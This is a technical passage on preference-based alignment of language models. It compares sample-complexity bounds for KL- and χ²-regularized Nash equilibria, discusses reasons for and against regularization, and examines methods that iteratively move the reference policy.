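This choice of η is larger than necessary for many games. When people prefer A to B 70% of the time, η = 38 brings the exact equilibrium policy within 0.01 of the original value, whereas L/ε is 460. But games with smaller margins come close to the bound. When A beats B 59.2% of the time and η = 50, the preference for A exactly offsets the reference policy's bias toward B, so the regularized equilibrium gives each response half the time. A policy that always answers A beats this equilibrium in 54.6% of comparisons, compared with the inequality's limit of 59.2%. A general rule could therefore reduce η by at most a factor of about two in this setting.

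The results in the last column of the table come from substituting η = 2L/ε and a regularized gap of ε/2 into the published bounds, and do not appear in the papers. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, and C is each theorem's own coverage coefficient.

| Theorem | Comparisons for a regularized gap of ε | Comparisons for an error of ε in the original game |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, plug-in | (η + η³)C/ε | L³C/ε⁴ |
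| Wu and colleagues, plug-in | η³e^(8η)C/ε | (L³C/ε⁴) e^(16L/ε) |
| Zhao and colleagues, one-player pessimism (KL-PCB) | ηC/ε | LC/ε² |
| Ye and colleagues, pessimism | C/ε² | C/ε² |

The theorem with the slow rate gives the best result here. Its bound does not contain η, so weakening the penalty changes the required sample size only through C. Every fast rate has become 1/ε² or worse, and no proof could have avoided this in general, since even the unregularized game with two responses requires about 1/ε² comparisons when the margin is small. Ji and colleagues' threshold for one player leads to the same conclusion, because the fast rate holds there only while η is below about 1/ε, and 2L/ε is above that whenever L exceeds 1/2.

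The plug-in estimator's guarantees are weak partly because the proofs are loose. No policy can give a response more than 1/p times as often as the reference does, so once η exceeds L, the factor 1/p² can replace e^(2η) in the direct proof for reference coverage. With N candidate models and both responses drawn from the reference, the plug-in estimator then needs order L log N/(p²ε²) comparisons, with no exponential in 1/ε. If the data determine every payoff to within 1/η, the bound of Zhang and colleagues also improves, to LC/ε² plus an initial requirement of order L²D²_max/ε², where D²_max is the largest extrapolation factor at any pair.

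For the 1% game with an error of 0.05, a million candidate models and a coverage coefficient of 50, the pessimistic theorem requires about 43 million comparisons. The bound of Zhang and colleagues requires about 6 trillion, after converting from their payoffs in [−1, 1], and the improved reference-coverage bound requires 2.5 billion. This game needs far fewer. A learner who knows that the margin is at least 0.2 needs only 38 comparisons of A with B, which about 1,900 pairs of reference responses would supply.

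### A penalty that removes the coverage condition

The one-player result of Zhao and colleagues for more strongly curved penalties, which needs neither pessimism nor a coverage coefficient, at first looks much better than any of these. The penalties have the form

D_f(π‖π_ref) = average over responses from π_ref of f(π(y)/π_ref(y))

where f is α-strongly convex, meaning that its second derivative is at least α everywhere. With data from the reference policy, the number of samples needed is of order η log N/(αε), and a lower bound of the same order shows that the rate is essentially the best possible.

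KL does not qualify because its curvature shrinks as the policy gives a response more often than the reference does. It corresponds to f(x) = x log x, where x is the density ratio between the policy and the reference. The second derivative is 1/x, which is only 0.01 at a ratio of 100. The χ² divergence corresponds to f(x) = (x − 1)²/2, whose second derivative is 1 at every ratio.

The loss is again the gap between a convex function and its tangent, and the proof bounds that function's second derivative by η/α times the reference probabilities. An error on a response therefore counts in proportion to how often the reference policy produces that response, which is also how often it appears in the data. Under KL, an error counts in proportion to the response's probability under a softmax policy, which can be much larger than its probability under the reference policy.

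In the two-response game, let p be the reference probability of A. With the χ² penalty, the equilibrium probability of A is p + 0.2ηp(1 − p), as long as this is below 1. An error of e in the estimated preference adds a loss of ηp(1 − p)e²/2. Among n comparisons of reference responses, about 2p(1 − p)n compare A with B, so e² averages 0.21/(2p(1 − p)n). The factor p(1 − p) cancels, and the average loss is about 0.053η/n however rare A is. With the KL penalty, the loss is ηa(1 − a)e²/2, where a is A's equilibrium probability, so p(1 − p) no longer cancels. When p is 1%, the average KL loss is 2.6 times the χ² loss at η = 5 and 25 times the χ² loss at η = 23, where a is one half.

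The χ² penalty achieves this by keeping the target close to the data. In the 1% game, its equilibrium puts probability 2.0% on A at η = 5 and 10.9% at η = 50, where the KL equilibrium puts 99.6%. The χ² equilibrium does not reach "always A" until η = 500. Zhao and colleagues' intuition for the missing coverage coefficient is also that the stronger penalty keeps both the optimal and the learned policy near the reference.

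When performance is measured by plain reward, the sample complexity depends on coverage again. The conversion inequality holds with χ² in place of KL, and the divergence of "always A" from the reference is then 49.5 instead of 4.6. Reaching an error of ε against a comparison policy with divergence χ² requires an η of order χ²/ε, and therefore on the order of χ² log N/ε² samples. The quantity 1 + 2χ² equals the single-policy coverage coefficient in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, and for "always A" it is 100, the density ratio.

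That paper reaches the same slow rate by analysing the unpenalized reward directly. For a penalty of weight β, its bound is the sum of a statistical term of order √(C/n), a bias of order βC and an overoptimization error of order 1/(βn). The best β is of order 1/√(Cn), so the penalty shrinks as data accumulate. The two papers use essentially the same regularizer, but one gets a fast rate with no coverage condition while the other gets a slow rate with a coverage coefficient. The main difference is that only the fast-rate paper counts the penalty as part of the goal.

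In simulations by Zhao and colleagues, the loss falls at close to the 1/n rate under both the KL and χ² penalties, but it depends on coverage only under KL. The group also ran experiments on MNIST images of handwritten digits, comparing a reference policy that chooses uniformly with one that puts half of its probability on a single action. Under KL, the two policies gave clearly different losses until the sample was large, while under χ² the difference disappeared at a much smaller sample size. All these experiments measure loss in the penalized objective, so they confirm the theorem but can't show whether the policies earn more reward. The theorem, like the group's pessimistic one, doesn't cover cyclic preferences.

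### Reasons to want the regularized equilibrium

None of this matters if the regularized equilibrium is what developers want. Ye and colleagues argue that it is, mainly because a fitted preference model is accurate only near its training data. Munos and colleagues give the same reason, among others, for using the KL penalty.

Suppose that people prefer B in the 1% game, so A wins only 30% of the time. If the learner has 100 comparisons, about two of them are between A and B, and there is a 9% chance that A wins both. If it does, the plug-in learner without a penalty always answers A and loses to "always B" 70% of the time. With the penalty at η = 5, it answers A 11% of the time and loses 52% of the time.

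This is a good argument for a penalty when data are scarce, but it gives little reason to keep η fixed as data accumulate. With η = 5, the policy stays at 2.7% even after 10,000 comparisons have shown that A is better.

Collecting more labels of the same kind does not remove errors in the labels themselves. Ye and colleagues point out that labelers may be unrepresentative, or may make mistakes for lack of time, attention or care. They describe η as reflecting how much the developer trusts the source of the preferences. On this view, a permanent penalty makes sense. But the sample-complexity theorems assume that the labels come from the same function P that defines the game, so they do not show how to choose η for this purpose.

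Developers may also want to retain skills that the initial model may have in areas the preference prompts do not cover. A KL penalty discourages all changes to the model's behavior, so it penalizes correcting a bad habit as much as losing a skill.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence on retention in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for four rounds with a method that repeatedly replaces the reference policy. The average score on six general benchmarks rose slightly, from 33.2 to 34.0. The largest drop was on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, from 42.3 to 40.9. Replacing the original reference did little visible damage here, though four rounds is a short run.

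Ye and colleagues also favor the penalty because it keeps the policy random, as language models normally are. The original equilibrium of the 1% game always gives the same answer. Cyclic preferences produce a random equilibrium without any penalty, so this argument is strongest when one response beats all the others, or when several are equally good and varying them does as well in the original game as repeating one.

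Stability is another argument for the regularized equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* proves that its regularized equilibrium changes at most in proportion to a change in the preference model, and uses this to bound how far replacing a single record can move the learned policy. The unregularized equilibrium does not have this property in general.

The case against regularization is that the equilibrium loses the property that motivated the game, a win rate of at least 50% against every rival. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) calls this property "robust alignment" and notes that adding the penalty forfeits it. In its example with three responses, B beats A 90% of the time, C beats B 90% of the time, and A beats C 80% of the time. The original equilibrium gives A, B and C probabilities of 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. If the reference gives them probabilities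 of 20%, 50% and 30%, the regularized equilibrium at η = 5 is about 22%, 33% and 45%, and always answering C beats it 57% of the time.

### Moving the reference policy

Wang et al. and Liu et al. try to keep the benefits of the penalty without its bias. Their methods solve the regularized game, make the solution the new reference policy, and repeat. The penalty can stay equally strong throughout because it always measures distance from the latest policy.

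Let π be the current reference, π′ the regularized equilibrium computed from it, and π° an equilibrium of the original game. The softmax formula for π′ gives

KL(π°‖π) − KL(π°‖π′) = KL(π′‖π) + η[P(π° ≻ π′) − 1/2]

The bracket can't be negative, because π° wins at least half its comparisons against any policy. Each round therefore brings the policy closer to π° by at least the distance the policy moved. The policy stops moving only when the reference is an equilibrium of the original game. In the three-response example with η = 5, each round removes about 31% of the remaining distance, based on a linear approximation near the equilibrium.

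When a reward determines the preferences linearly, the game splits into one-player problems, and each round of moving the reference multiplies the current odds by the same factor. K rounds at inverse temperature η therefore produce exactly the same policy as one round at Kη. In the 1% game, ten rounds at η = 5 raise A's probability to 2.7%, 7%, 17% and eventually 99.6%, the same as a single round at η = 50. The density ratio rises to nearly 100. With cyclic preferences, K rounds at η and one round at Kη produce different policies, but the ratio to the original reference can still grow by a factor of e^η in every round.

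The convergence theorem in *COMAL* assumes that the original game has an equilibrium that gives positive probability to every response available to the initial model. The 1% game has no such equilibrium, although the method converges there. *NashPG* (2025), which applies iterative refinement to games more generally, proves convergence under a similar interior condition. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a related scheme, adding a second, temporary penalty to stabilize training. It keeps the original reference in the objective, so it converges to the regularized equilibrium rather than that of the original game.

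An algorithm can also drop the reference from its objective. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that a fixed regularizer unavoidably introduces bias in the original game. It analyses optimistic multiplicative weights, a self-play rule in which each player predicts the opponent's next move from the last one. If a full-support equilibrium exists, the error eventually shrinks by a constant factor per step. That factor depends on the cube of the smallest equilibrium probability. With 1,000 responses, this probability is at most 1/1,000, so the guaranteed progress per step is on the order of one part in a billion or less.

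Updating the reference policy helps in experiments, but it is unclear how much of the gain comes from removing bias. Wang and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for safety. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's responses to the initial model's in 51.8% of cases after one round and 79.5% after three, with ties counted separately. A run with a fixed reference did clearly worse.

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model for up to 42 iterations and compared the best checkpoints of several methods. Their method won 51.3% of comparisons against the closest fixed-reference method, a lead within the margin of error for the benchmark's 805 prompts. The fixed-reference run used a KL weight of about 0.00067, or η = 1,500. At that strength, the penalty alone could let a rival policy with a divergence of 25 win at most 51.7% of comparisons against an exact equilibrium,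 so there was little bias left to remove. The same preference model supplied the training labels and judged the results, so the comparison tests how well each method solves the game rather than how well the policies please people.

These convergence results are all stated in rounds or steps of optimization and do not bound the number of human comparisons. In the experiments, both groups used a preference model to label the responses of each new policy. A learner with a fixed dataset could fit P̂ once and update the reference policy within the fitted game, but it would then approach the unregularized equilibrium of P̂, which may exploit errors in P̂.

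The fast-rate theorems do not prevent this when a learner applies them round by round. Suppose all the data come from the first reference policy. After K rounds, the new reference may produce a pair of responses up to e^(2Kη) times as often as it appears in the data, so the reference coverage coefficient can grow by a factor of e^(2η) per round. Ten rounds at η = 5 allow a factor of e^100, the same factor the direct proof gives for one round at η = 50. The cap of 1/p² also applies, and it limits the factor to 10,000 in the 1% game.

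Offline bounds for the original game with general preferences do exist, but they come from methods that keep the reference fixed. The pessimistic algorithm of Ye and colleagues works without a penalty. The self-play method in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* fits the preferences by least squares and then repeatedly improves the policy under a mixture of χ² and KL penalties. With enough unlabeled responses, the weight of this penalty falls as about 1/√n, and for payoffs in [−1, 1] the duality gap of the original game is at most of order

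shortfall(C) + C log(|Π||𝓛|/δ)/√n

for any C ≥ 1. Here |Π| and |𝓛| are the numbers of candidate policies and preference functions. The shortfall is what a rival loses by staying within a χ² divergence of C from the reference instead of giving the best possible reply. If every candidate policy lies within that distance, the shortfall is zero and an error of ε takes order C²/ε² comparisons, although the paper's text puts it at C/ε². The guarantee applies to a policy drawn at random from all the training rounds, not to the last one.
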